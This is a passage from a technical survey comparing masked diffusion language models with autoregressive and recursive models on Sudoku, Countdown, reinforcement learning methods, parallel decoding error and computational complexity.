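| 32 | 94.8% |
| 64 | 96.7% |

The model had trained with at most 16 rounds, so it learned an update that keeps working for many more. Sghaier and colleagues trained a 27M-parameter transformer to give the solution in a single pass, using the same data as their 7M recursive network. The transformer solved none of the Sudokus in Waugh's benchmark, while TRM solved 46.7% before they changed it.

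But when Sghaier and colleagues ran TRM for 100 times as many rounds on a mixed set of puzzles, its score rose only from 81.2% to 83.4%. They found that a failed run often gets stuck near a wrong answer and keeps returning to it. Adding random noise to the working memory lets some runs escape. For example, 8 of 100 noisy runs solved a puzzle that the ordinary model had failed.

Their method runs 100 noisy attempts and keeps the one the network itself rates most likely to be correct. This raised TRM's score on Sudoku-Extreme from 87.3% to 98.75% without further training. As with Yu and colleagues' draft refinement, much of the final gain comes from generating several candidates and choosing among them.

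### What diffusion adds to repetition

Diffusion and recursion can also be combined. In *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning*, Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues (2026) built a continuous diffusion model that carries a hidden state from step to step. It solved 99.90% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles when run for 10,000 steps. Its attention connects only cells that share a row, column or box, so part of Sudoku's rules is built into the design.

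Their experiments tested the effects of diffusion in training and at test time separately. Training normally moved from heavy noise to clean grids. The score fell to 82.73% when the noise level stayed fixed during training, and to zero when training used no noise. But the model didn't need gradual denoising to solve a puzzle at test time. The 99.90% score came from replacing every unknown cell with fresh, maximum noise after each step, while the usual gradual schedule gave 99.56%. With no noise at test time, the score was 49.39%.

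The hidden state carries progress from one step to the next, and models without it improved more slowly and reached lower scores. Rozonover and colleagues likewise found that passing hidden states between steps helped masked diffusion a great deal. Repetition therefore seems to account for much of the performance at test time, while diffusion supplies a useful series of training problems. The result doesn't apply directly to masked language models, because this model adds noise to continuous values and can change every unknown cell at each step.

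In *Looped Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran two early layers of a masked diffusion model up to 12 times within each pass. At 170 million parameters, the looped model needed up to 3.3 times less training computation to predict text as well as an ordinary masked model. On Sudoku with a restricted filling order, it solved puzzles that a shallow model without loops couldn't. On the GSM8K word problems, looping also did better than adding ordinary layers with the same computation per training step. Masked diffusion models can evidently benefit from more repetition than their unmasking steps provide.

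### Small datasets and repeated passes

TRM learned from only 1,000 puzzles, which may make recursion look more dependable than it is. When Glass and colleagues retrained another recursive network, RSM, on the same small dataset, it fitted nearly all the training puzzles but solved at most 20.5% of new ones. RSM's original developer had reported 97.5% after training it on all 3.8 million puzzles and using extra rounds at test time. That result is more comparable to that of Yu and colleagues' masked diffusion model, which solved 12.3% after training on as many puzzles.

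Regularisation, any method that keeps a network from memorising its training data, also has a large effect. STRM blends each new network output into a running average at different speeds. Without this averaging, it solved 55.0% of the test puzzles instead of 91.2%, although its training accuracy rose to 99.3%. TRM's accuracy on new puzzles fell from a peak of 88.3% to 77.3% by the end of training. A comparison can therefore change by ten points or more depending on when researchers stop training.

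The same issue affects comparisons between diffusion and autoregressive models on ordinary text. In 2025, researchers found that masked diffusion models kept improving over many passes through a limited dataset, while autoregressive models began to overfit much sooner. One possible explanation is that masking works as data augmentation, because it creates different gaps in a text on each pass, while an autoregressive model gets the same prediction tasks every time. Another is that the diffusion models used more total computation before reaching their best scores.

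In later experiments, stronger regularisation, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, gave autoregressive models some of the same benefit. This suggests that the advantage comes partly from the randomness in masked training and not from the way diffusion models generate text. The advantage also matters mainly when data is scarce, because learning more from each text is less valuable when new text is plentiful and computation is the limit.

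### Matching the baseline to the claim

Different claims about diffusion need different baselines. A model that writes out a Sudoku solution row by row is a fair baseline only for the claim that diffusion beats that way of answering.

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive models can't solve these puzzles | An autoregressive model that can choose its cells or write its working first |
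| Diffusion models find a good order without expert help | An autoregressive model trained on finished grids in many orders, which then picks cells by its own confidence |
| Diffusion reaches the answer more cheaply | Models with equal accuracy, counting all computation, including written searches and beam search |
| Diffusion learns more from limited data | Models trained on the same puzzles, each well regularised and stopped at its best |
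| Diffusion matters more than repeated computation | A recursive network with the same size, data and number of network calls |

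## Do large pretrained diffusion models keep the advantage on puzzles?

The puzzle models discussed so far were mostly small and trained on many examples of one kind of puzzle. A general model with billions of parameters is trained mainly on ordinary text, and its prompt may include only a few solved puzzles. Large pretrained diffusion models have done well against autoregressive models of similar size, but mostly in tests that allow little written reasoning. Few experiments have given both kinds of model the same training.

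### Dream 7B and its autoregressive parent

Dream 7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model, and then trained as a masked diffusion model on 580 billion tokens of text, mathematics and code. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, compared it with three other models on puzzles that none of them had specifically trained for:

| Model | Countdown | Sudoku | Trip planning |
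|---|---|---|---|
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 16.0% | 81.0% | 17.8% |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 13.2% | 46.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (autoregressive) | 6.2% | 21.0% | 3.6% |
| LLaMA3 8B (autoregressive) | 3.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

The prompt contained eight solved examples, or two for trip planning. In trip planning, the model gets a list of cities, the number of days to spend in each and the available direct flights, and has to write an itinerary. In one problem, flights connect Istanbul and Budapest, and one goes from Dubrovnik to Istanbul. No flight goes to Dubrovnik, so the trip has to start there. Qwen2.5 started in Istanbul and ended with a flight from Budapest to Dubrovnik that wasn't on the list, while Dream started in Dubrovnik. As in the star graph, the first choice depends on what comes later in the route.

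The Sudoku puzzles are much easier than those in most of the specialist experiments. The example in the paper is a 4×4 grid with only six empty cells. Dream's 24-token output limit for Sudoku also fits a 4×4 grid but is far too short for a 9×9 one. On the example, Qwen2.5 changed four of the ten given digits, so it failed partly because it miscopied the puzzle.

Because Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights, this comparison controls for more differences than most. But Ye and colleagues didn't continue training Qwen2.5 from left to right on the same 580 billion tokens, so some of Dream's lead could come from the extra data.

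The scores also depend heavily on the prompt and the answer format. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (Raajesh, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports Sudoku scores of 2.1% to 14.0% for Dream and 5.7% to 27.7% for LLaDA before any puzzle training. Its puzzles are also 4×4, but the prompt has three examples and the preset answer length is 128 to 512 tokens. LLaDA's lead over LLaMA on Countdown isn't stable either. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026), instruction-tuned versions of the two models scored the same on three-number puzzles, and both gained 12.1 points when the prompt included a written plan.

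### Full-size Sudoku with 50 training puzzles

*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* includes a small test on 9×9 grids. The researchers generated 150 puzzles, used 50 for training and tested the models on the other 100. They prompted the models to write the completed grid without any reasoning.

| Model | Passes through the training puzzles | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
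| LLaDA-flash, 100B (diffusion) | 0 | 78% |
| Qwen3-80B-next (autoregressive) | 0 | 63% |
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 0 | 9% |
| Dream 7B | 5 | 65% |
| Dream 7B | 10 | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B (autoregressive) | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 55% |

With 100 test puzzles, the 15-point gap between the two large models has a margin of error of about 12 points. The models also differ in size and training data, so the gap is weak evidence about diffusion itself. LLaDA-flash generates text in blocks, usually of 32 tokens, which would hold less than two rows of the grid, including commas and brackets. If the test used that block size, LLaDA-flash's lead can't come from choosing freely among all the empty cells.

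The difference between the fine-tuned models is too large to be explained by the choice of test puzzles. Dream learned much more from each pass, as expected if masking creates new prediction tasks every time. But Qwen3-8B was still improving quickly when its training stopped, so the table doesn't show how well it would do with more training. The printed example has 40 clues, as many as the easiest puzzles in the clue-count experiments, where small masked models trained from scratch solved 92%.

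A second test used 5×5 grids of interlocking equations, with every row and column equation having to hold. After five passes through 50 training puzzles, LLaDA-8B solved 42% and Dream 40%, while Qwen3-8B solved none. Qwen3-8B reached 25% after ten passes. Without fine-tuning, however, Qwen3-80B-next did best with 26.3%, ahead of the 16-billion-parameter LLaDA-mini with 15.8%. (These percentages imply 95 test puzzles, although the paper gives the number as 100.)

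The paper concludes that architecture matters more than scale on such tasks, but its results on the Zebra-style puzzles in ZebraLogic don't fit that conclusion well. Qwen3-80B-next, an autoregressive model, scored 95.6%, while LLaDA-flash, a diffusion model, scored 82.1%. LLaDA-flash fell to 74.6% with blocks of 64 tokens and 50.8% with blocks of 128. Among smaller models, LLaDA-mini beat the similarly sized Qwen3-14B by 62.5% to 49.0%, but Qwen3-8B scored 37.5% while three diffusion models of its size scored between 11% and 14%. One likely reason the top ranking differs from the one on Sudoku and equations is that only the prompts for those two tasks ruled out written reasoning.

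### DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4

More recently, Trainin and colleagues compared the diffusion model DiffusionGemma with its autoregressive parent, Gemma 4. They tested both, along with Dream and two Qwen models, on 2,976 Countdown problems, 100 Sudokus and 1,600 trip-planning problems, using Dream's prompting method and no fine-tuning.

DiffusionGemma did best on Countdown and Sudoku. A Sudoku grid fits inside one of its blocks, so the model can fill and revise the cells in any order. It did much worse than the other models on trip planning, largely because the scoring program couldn't parse its answers.

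Gemma 4 can write out its reasoning, which should reduce the disadvantage of writing from left to right. But DiffusionGemma also has a thinking mode, and Google gave it further supervised training and reinforcement learning during the conversion. Trainin and colleagues warn against treating the result as a causal comparison of the two ways of generating text.

A better test would fine-tune both models on the same puzzles, which is possible because both models' weights are public. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* provides instructions and a worked example for fine-tuning. Researchers could also run the fine-tuned DiffusionGemma from left to right to see how much of any lead depends on how it generates text.

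### Why reinforcement learning is harder for diffusion models

The largest gains on these puzzles have come from reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The update is an average of

$$R(c, x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid c)$$

over sampled answers, where $R$ is the reward for answer $x$ to prompt $c$, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to that answer, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights.

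An autoregressive model can compute this probability in one pass by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. A masked diffusion model could have written the same answer in many ways, so its probability is a sum:

$$\pi_\theta(x \mid c) = \sum_{z \,:\, z^T = x} \pi_\theta(z \mid c)$$

Here $z$ is a complete run of the sampler, from all masks to the finished answer $z^T$. Filling 16 cells one at a time allows about 21 trillion orders, so nobody can compute the sum directly.

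Early methods estimated an answer's log probability instead of computing it exactly. A 2025 method called d1 treats the answer's tokens as independent of one another. Others use the masked training loss with its sign reversed, which gives a lower bound on the log probability. Raising this bound is a safe way to make a good answer more likely, but lowering it may not make a bad answer less likely. For example, if the true log probability is −10 and the bound is −12, training could lower the bound to −15 and leave the true value unchanged.

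Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, deal with this by using two bounds. Their method raises the lower bound for answers that score above the average of their group and pushes down an upper bound for those that score below it. Because the upper bound is hard to estimate reliably, the final version uses an equal mix of the two bounds for bad answers. The researchers tested the choices separately on LLaDA-8B, averaging over three answer lengths:

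| Treatment of below-average answers | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 45.5% | 68.8% |
| Push down the lower bound | 67.1% | 82.4% |
| Push down the upper bound | 69.3% | 86.1% |
| Push down a mix of the two | 69.9% | 90.0% |

Learning from bad answers matters a lot, even with the flawed lower bound. The choice of masks also affects accuracy. LLaDA generates text in blocks, so its input at each step consists of finished blocks on the left, one partly filled block, and fully masked blocks on the right. Using this pattern instead of random masks to estimate the bounds raised Countdown accuracy from 62.8% to 69.9% for the mixed version, and from 45.4% to 69.3% for the version with only the upper bound.

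### LLaDA before and after training

These are the accuracies for LLaDA-8B with answers of 256 tokens:

| Training | Sudoku (4×4) | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| None on these puzzles | 27.7% | 16.8% |
| d1 | 32.5% | 30.9% |
| wd1 | 32.1% | 52.3% |
| UniGRPO | 67.0% | 43.0% |
| SPG | 94.0% | 70.7% |
| Mask-aware gradients (July 2026) | 94.9% | 71.4% |

The d1 row shows results without the supervised fine-tuning that is normally part of that method. For each method, Wang and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the best average test accuracy, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

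Only 288 completed 4×4 Sudoku grids exist, so a model could memorise them all. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues split the puzzles by solution so that no test solution appeared in training. They kept three solved examples in the prompt because without them LLaDA produced too few useful answers to learn from.

Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to answer in the required form and length. Before training, LLaDA scored 5.7% on Sudoku with 128-token answers and 27.7% with 256-token answers. After SPG training, it scored 82.9% and 94.0%. Dream ended lower, rising from 2.1% with 256-token answers to 72.4% with SPG and 74.1% with mask-aware gradients. Both scores are below the 81.0% that Ye and colleagues reported for short, direct answers without puzzle training.

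The trained LLaDA's Countdown result is modest compared with those of specialist models. These problems have three numbers, and even a small autoregressive model solved about 96% of such problems in *Beyond Autoregression*. The test sets and the amount of training differ, but the trained LLaDA is clearly below the limit of what either kind of model can do.

### Rewarding the order as well as the tokens

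SPG rewards the model for its tokens but not for the order in which it wrote them. Raajesh and colleagues include both. At each step, their sampler draws the positions to keep at random, favouring the confident ones. The chance of drawing position $k$ first is

$$\frac{\exp(v_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/\tau)}$$

where $v_k$ is the log probability of the predicted token, $\tau$ is a temperature and the sum covers all masked positions. Suppose only two cells are left and their predicted digits have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. With $\tau = 0.5$, the sampler picks the first cell 80% of the time. Ordinary confidence decoding would always pick it.

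Because the choice of position now has a probability, training can reinforce choices that led to a correct answer. This method avoids summing over orders by rewarding the run that the sampler took. It still uses an approximation, grouping many steps into a few segments to save computation. Ni and colleagues' JustGRPO instead avoids the sum by training in left-to-right order.

On mathematics and code, adding the order to the reward raised scores by about two to four points over the same method without it. The puzzle experiments don't include that comparison. The gains over SPG were 0.9 to 3.1 points on Sudoku and 0.5 to 0.7 on Countdown, depending on the answer length. These gains are small, and they compare results from separate papers. When Raajesh and colleagues reran SPG's public code on school-level word problems, they got 83.9% instead of the published 86.1%, a larger difference than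 most of the puzzle gains.

DCoLT ("diffusion chain of lateral thought") had already made the order part of the reward in 2025. It trains an extra output layer to choose positions, whereas the newer method uses the model's existing token probabilities. In Raajesh and colleagues' comparison on word problems, DCoLT scored 84.3% after about 800 GPU-hours, and their own method scored 85.9% after about 160. DCoLT scored 80.1% when it used the same step-grouping approximation.

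### The missing autoregressive baseline

The reinforcement learning tables compare diffusion models only with one another. They show that LLaDA can learn these puzzles, but not that it learns them better than an autoregressive model would with the same problems, rewards and computation. The autoregressive model would also have the advantage of being able to compute the exact probability of each answer.

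*LaDiR* (2025) gives a rare direct comparison after supervised fine-tuning. It introduces a method that adds continuous diffusion to a language model, and it includes versions of the autoregressive LLaMA 8B and the diffusion model LLaDA 8B fine-tuned on Countdown. On four-number problems, the new method beat LLaMA by more than 25 points at pass@1 and LLaDA by more than 20, so LLaDA's lead over LLaMA was probably less than ten points. Diffusion had a far larger lead on four-number problems among the small task-specific models in *Beyond Autoregression*.

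## What does writing several tokens at once cost in accuracy?

A masked diffusion model can finish an answer in fewer passes than an autoregressive model only if it writes several tokens per step. It draws those tokens independently, so they may be inconsistent with each other.

Suppose the next two words should be either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. An accurate network gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. If the sampler fills both positions in one step, half of its answers are "New Angeles" or "Los York". If it fills one position first, the next pass conditions on that word, which determines the other.

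Taking the most likely word at each position can still produce a bad combination. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "New City". A model could produce this if the right answer were "Mexico City" with a probability of 0.45, "New York" with 0.30 and "New Delhi" with 0.25. The most likely first word is "New" (0.55) and the most likely second word is "City" (0.45), so choosing each word separately gives "New City", which is not one of the three answers.

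### The smallest possible loss

Total correlation measures how much information the sampler loses by drawing tokens separately. If $X$ is everything already visible and $Y$ is the set of tokens $y_i$ that the model writes in one step, it is

$$C(Y \mid X) = \sum_i H(y_i \mid X) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. In the first example, each word has one bit of uncertainty. The pair also has only one bit, because either word determines the other. The total correlation is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

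This number is a lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution is from the true one. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* splits the divergence for one step into two parts:

$$\text{KL} = C(Y \mid X) + \sum_i \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q_i)$$

$p_i$ is the true distribution of token $i$ and $q_i$ is the network's prediction. Better training can shrink the second part but not the first. Over several steps the losses add up, with each step's total correlation conditioned on the tokens already written. Kang and colleagues prove that the smallest achievable loss never rises as the number of steps grows, and that it reaches zero at one token per step.

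For simple tasks, the loss in accuracy can be calculated exactly. Shuffling a list of $n$ items at random has a total correlation of $n\log_2 n - \log_2 n!$ bits, or 3.4 bits for four items. A model that writes all four items at once produces a valid shuffle only 9.4% of the time, because it often repeats an item. Writing two at a time raises this to 37.5%, and writing one at a time always produces a valid shuffle. For a list of 20 items, writing two at a time produces a valid shuffle only 17.6% of the time.

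The bound applies to how well a model matches the whole distribution, so it doesn't translate directly into accuracy. A model that always wrote "New York" would never write an invalid pair, but would miss half of the valid answers.

### Puzzles with one answer and with several

A proper Sudoku has one solution, so the clues leave no uncertainty about any cell and the total correlation is zero. The same is true of a sum such as 2746 + 3258. A perfect network could write the whole grid or sum in one step. Real networks need more steps because they can't work out the hard cells in a single pass, though five passes were enough for most of Wang and colleagues' puzzles.

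Countdown puzzles often have several solutions. With the numbers 16, 4, 40 and 51 and a target of 87, a solution can start with either 16 ÷ 4 = 4 or 40 + 51 = 91. Suppose the two are equally likely and each number is one token. The two inputs, the operator and the result each have one bit of uncertainty, but the whole equation also has only one bit, because any one of these tokens determines the other three. Drawing the four tokens independently ignores three bits of dependence between them and gives a correct equation only one time in eight. The other draws mix the two equations, as in 16 + 51 = 4.

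In practice the loss of accuracy can be smaller, because a trained model may favour one solution. In *Beyond Autoregression*, single-step diffusion solved 75% of four-number problems and 12.7% of five-number ones, compared with best scores of 91.5% and 46.6% using more steps and the same training data. Single-step diffusion still did better than any autoregressive model in the paper. The drop on five-number problems doesn't show which source of error is responsible, because these problems also take more computation.

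### Tokens that are safe to write together

*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* measures parallelism independently of hardware by dividing the number of tokens in an answer by the number of effective steps, those in which at least one token gets its final value. An autoregressive model scores 1. The six-word translation of "Anna si è trasferita a Roma a maggio", written in three steps, scores 2.

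The researchers applied this to the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA-flash and looked at which tokens it tended to write in the same step. Most were line breaks, punctuation, the brackets and quotation marks of data formats, mathematical symbols and stock transitions. Such tokens follow from the text already visible and hardly depend on one another. For example, the first line of a loop in a program determines both the line break and the indentation that come after it, so their total correlation is close to zero.

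The model wrote more tokens at once in correct answers than in wrong ones. In mathematics, the number also rose over the course of correct answers but not wrong ones. Easy questions probably produce both confident predictions and correct answers, so this doesn't mean that writing more tokens at once improves accuracy. When the model got stuck repeating itself, it wrote five to seven times as many tokens at once as normal.

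The researchers also attribute the lower scores of models with large blocks to lost dependencies. LLaDA-flash scored 96.4% on the GSM8K word problems with blocks of 32 tokens, 96.1% with blocks of 64 and 62.9% with blocks of 128. But its score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, also fell, from 95.9% to 31.9%, and clashes between tokens are unlikely to explain that drop because the scored answer is a single choice. The researchers didn't control for the block size used in training, and the model may work badly with blocks far larger than those it was trained on.

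Results for another model, openPangu, are mixed. It scored 67.7% on the HumanEval programming tasks when it wrote only the most confident token per step, in blocks of 4, and 18.9% when it wrote every confident token per step, in blocks of 32. But on a set of 500 mathematics problems, writing one token per step scored lower, at 36% compared with 48%.

### Why correct text takes more steps than fluent text

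Imagine a text of 1,000 tokens made up of 500 unrelated pairs, each either "New York" or "Los Angeles". The sampler assigns every position at random to one of $N$ steps. The two words of a pair fall in the same step with probability $1/N$, and half of those pairs come out wrong:

| Steps | Wrong pairs | Chance that the whole text is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | almost zero |
| 100 | 0.5% | 8% |
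| 1,000 | 0.05% | 78% |

The share of wrong pairs doesn't depend on the length of the text, but a longer text is less likely to be fully correct. A text twice as long needs twice as many steps to have the same chance of being fully correct.

Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, prove more general versions of both results. The first concerns $n$-gram languages, in which each token depends only on the $n-1$ before it. To come within a margin set by $\epsilon$ of the best possible perplexity, a masked model needs a number of steps proportional to

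$$\frac{n-1}{\epsilon^n}$$

which doesn't grow with the length of the text, provided the text is long enough. The second result concerns whole sequences. Feng and colleagues construct a hidden Markov model, a random process whose unseen states produce the visible tokens, with a vocabulary of 16. To get even half of its sequences fully right, a masked model needs a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to their length.

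Both theorems assume that the network's predictions are nearly correct and that the sampler picks positions at random. The second theorem is about one artificial language, so it doesn't prove that every reasoning task needs as many steps as tokens. A well-chosen order can avoid the problem. In the text made of city names, the sampler could fill in the first word of every pair in one step and all the second words in the next, without errors, however long the text is.

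*Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) gives a matching upper bound on the error. After $T$ steps, the sampling error is at most proportional to the total information that the tokens carry about one another, divided by $T$. The error eventually stops falling because more steps don't correct the network's own prediction errors.

Feng and colleagues tested their predictions on artificial languages with sequences of up to 512 tokens. Masked models needed about 64 steps to match the perplexity of autoregressive models and were 1.57 times faster. But even with 2,048 steps they produced some invalid sequences, while the autoregressive models produced none. On GSM8K, a masked model with 1.1 billion parameters lost accuracy sharply when it had fewer steps than the number of tokens in the answer, which averaged about 30.

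On ordinary text, 32 steps were enough for a small masked model to match GPT-2 medium on generative perplexity, which measures how well another language model predicts the generated text. More steps can still make the text much more fluent. In a comparison by Lee and colleagues, the generative perplexity of an ordinary masked model fell from 116.7 with 64 steps to 42.6 with 1,024, while that of their looped model fell from 99.1 to 38.5. Looping can improve the prediction for each token, but it can't remove the loss from drawing tokens independently.

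### What a few steps can compute

Each step also lets a model do more computation. To add eight numbers, a model can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. This takes three steps, compared with seven for adding one number at a time. With 1,024 numbers, it takes ten steps instead of 1,023.

Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, work out what such parallel steps allow. For an input of length $N$, and with enough room for intermediate tokens, they prove the following:

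| Number of steps | What a masked diffusion model can solve |
|---|---|
| Constant | Only a limited class (AC⁰), which excludes telling whether a string has an odd number of 1s |
| Proportional to $\log N$ | Every pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check, including the odd-or-even test |
| A fixed power of $\log N$ | Together, for all powers, every problem that parallel computers can solve efficiently (NC) |
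| A fixed power of $N$ | Problems solvable in polynomial time, as with a chain of thought |

If a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory holds, an autoregressive model with only about $\log N$ tokens of chain of thought can't check all the patterns in the second row. With more tokens, it can do whatever the diffusion model does. A diffusion model can reproduce a chain of thought of $T$ tokens in $T$ steps, though it may need space that grows with the square of the length. An autoregressive model can need on the order of $T^3$ tokens of chain of thought to simulate $T$ steps of such a diffusion model.

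Svete and Sabharwal also prove that masked diffusion and looped transformers with blank tokens for extra workspace solve the same problems in the same number of rounds and differ only slightly in the space they need. This fits the Sudoku results, where recursive networks also gain from repeated computation.

Some problems, such as finding the best solution under linear constraints (linear programming), gain little from parallel steps. If NC, the class of problems that can be solved quickly in parallel, is smaller than the class of all polynomial-time problems, as most researchers believe, then linear programming needs a long sequence of steps. An autoregressive model does that work with less computation because it can reuse stored results.

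These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they do not show that training finds them. They assume that the model chooses ideal positions to fill and can rewrite tokens, although extra space can replace rewriting. If the sampler instead picks positions at random and the network predicts every gap perfectly, extra steps add no power, because such a network could already predict the final answer directly from the input.

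The number of tokens written per step also affects what a model can compute. *LED* (2026) proves that with blocks of constant size and about $\log n$ steps, standard masked diffusion stays within TC⁰, the same class that limits a chain of thought of that length. A model that writes only a few tokens per step cannot do the wide parallel computation in the addition example.

### What rewriting adds

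Masked models that can't change a token once it is written have to keep every intermediate result. Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers*, calculate how much space this takes using Boolean circuits, which compute in layers of simple logic gates. A diffusion model can reproduce a circuit in one step per layer, while the known construction for an autoregressive model takes one step per gate. For a circuit with 100 layers of 1,000 gates, a diffusion model that can't change its tokens needs 100,000 tokens of space in their construction. One that can return tokens to the masked state needs 2,014, and one that can change tokens directly needs 1,007.

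Rewriting can also save steps. Suppose the task is to generate a random string with an even number of 1s. Jiang and colleagues prove that a plain masked model can't do this in any constant number of steps if it has no extra tokens to work with and its network belongs to AC⁰. The last tokens would have to make the total even, and such a network can't compute whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

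A model that can revise its tokens needs only two steps to write a random string of bits with an even number of 1s. It first writes random bits followed by a 0, such as 1 0 0 1 0. It then replaces each bit after the first with 1 if it differs from the original bit before it, or 0 if they match, which gives 1 1 0 1 1. The number of 1s is always even, and each new bit depends on at most two old ones.

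*On Powerful Ways to Generate* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about hard search problems. If a masked model can't rewrite tokens, it can do an amount of work limited to roughly the cube of its context length, so a long search needs an enormous context. Rewriting lets the model reuse the same space, although the search may still take a very long time. After training on only 100 Sudoku puzzles, the paper's model, which can remask tokens, solved 99.28% of new ones.

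They also prove that writing tokens in any order adds little computational power by itself. If a model writes one token per step, a left-to-right version of the same network can do the same computation by writing each token's position before the token, as Shah and colleagues' Sudoku model did.

How much computation rewriting takes depends on what one counts. Jiang and colleagues count rounds and let the model rewrite any number of tokens in each, while *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) counts every rewrite. The latter agrees that rewriting makes diffusion models much more powerful, but proves a limit on them that holds even when they can both remask and revise.

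### Tests on simple lists and sentences

Kang and colleagues tested the effect of parallel writing on 17 tasks that autoregressive models find easy. Ten of them involve a queue of customers. These are results for LLaDA 1.5, an improved version of LLaDA-8B, with three to six names in the queue:

| Task | Total correlation | One name at a time | More tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the queue | 0 | Near-perfect | Stays near-perfect |
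| Replace the name at a given place | 0 | Below 50% | Stays about the same |
| Replace one name at random | Below 1.44 bits | Near-perfect | Falls quickly |
| Shuffle the queue | Grows with length | Near-perfect | Falls to zero |

As one might expect, the second task is harder than the third when the model writes one token per step. Writing several tokens at once reverses the ranking, as the theory predicts. Fine-tuning on the tasks separated the two kinds of error. It raised accuracy on the second task to nearly 100%, even with several tokens per step, but accuracy on the last two still fell as the model wrote more tokens at once.

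Writing several tokens at once also reduced accuracy more on a puzzle with many valid solutions. A Latin square, a grid in which no symbol repeats in a row or column, usually has many solutions, while a standard Sudoku has one. LLaDA 1.5 did better on Latin squares than on Sudoku when it wrote one token at a time, but this lead disappeared when it wrote several at once. In writing tasks, grammar suffered least in paraphrases, where the source text restricts the choice of words, and most in sentences built from unrelated words.

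The commercial diffusion model Mercury was nearly perfect at reversing lists of 5 to 20 names, but its accuracy at shuffling them fell sharply as the lists got longer. Shuffling was the easier task for autoregressive models. Asking LLaDA 1.5 to reason first reduced the accuracy lost to parallel writing, because the reasoning determines many of the choices in the final answer. But reasoning first took eight times as many tokens, which cancels much of the gain in speed.

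### Adaptive thresholds

Confidence thresholds can reduce these errors by letting the sampler write many tokens at once only where the network assigns them a high probability. If no position passes the threshold, the sampler fills only the one with the highest confidence. In the "New York" example, both words have a probability of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.9 makes the sampler write them one at a time.

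Writing near-certain tokens at the same time works because they rarely clash. If the network's probabilities are accurate and each of $k$ tokens has a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, the probability that all of them are right is at least $1-k\epsilon$. For five tokens at 0.99, that is at least 0.95. The guarantee weakens as the number of tokens grows. For example, if the task is to replace one random name in a list of 20, each name has a 0.95 chance of staying. With a threshold of 0.9, the sampler keeps all 20 names at once and never makes the replacement.

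DiffusionGemma's limit on total entropy per step accounts for the number of tokens. The tokens' total correlation can't exceed the sum of their entropies, so if the network's probabilities are accurate, the limit also bounds the loss.

In Kang and colleagues' tests, high thresholds gave better accuracy than writing a fixed number of tokens per step. With low thresholds, accuracy fell quickly because many positions could pass at once. An oracle that used the correct answers to choose the best threshold for each problem was much faster than a single threshold at similar accuracy. Because it needed those answers, the result shows only how much a better rule could gain.

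Learned rules, such as Sakurai and colleagues' extra network, recover some of the lost accuracy. *DAPD* (2026) instead uses the model's attention to estimate which masked tokens depend on one another, so the sampler can avoid writing those tokens at the same time.

Fewer steps don't always save time, as *DAPD* points out. Each diffusion step processes every position, and Jiang and colleagues note that a step can take longer than an autoregressive step if the hardware can't handle all the positions in parallel.

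## How do diffusion models score on mathematics and coding?

The claim that diffusion models have caught up with autoregressive models on mathematics and code can mean that they answer as well, that they do so faster, or that they reason better. As of late 2026, they answer as well mainly when the comparison is between base models (those without instruction tuning) and on easier tests. There is good evidence that they can match autoregressive quality at higher speed when an autoregressive mode checks the output, and weaker evidence otherwise. There is very little evidence outside puzzles that they reason better.

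Most of the evidence comes from a few standard tests. Besides GSM8K, HumanEval and MBPP, they include MATH, a set of competition problems, and MATH-500, a sample of 500 of them. AIME is an American contest for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year. LiveCodeBench uses recent programming-contest problems, which are less likely to appear in a model's training data.

### Training from scratch

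In early 2025, LLaDA scored about as well as LLaMA3 8B on 15 standard tasks, according to *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models*. It trailed stronger autoregressive models such as Qwen2.5. LLaDA was a first attempt, and Nie and colleagues ran it once without tuning the settings.

Its successor, iLLaDA, is a better test of what diffusion training can do without borrowed weights. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, kept the size at 8 billion parameters but increased the training data from 2.3 to 12 trillion tokens. They compared it with Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model from 2024 trained on 18 trillion:

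| Test | iLLaDA base | Qwen2.5 base | iLLaDA instruct | Qwen2.5 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.9% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 91.6% |
| MATH | 38.4% | 41.1% | 56.7% | 75.5% |
| HumanEval | 50.0% | 56.7% | 65.9% | 84.8% |
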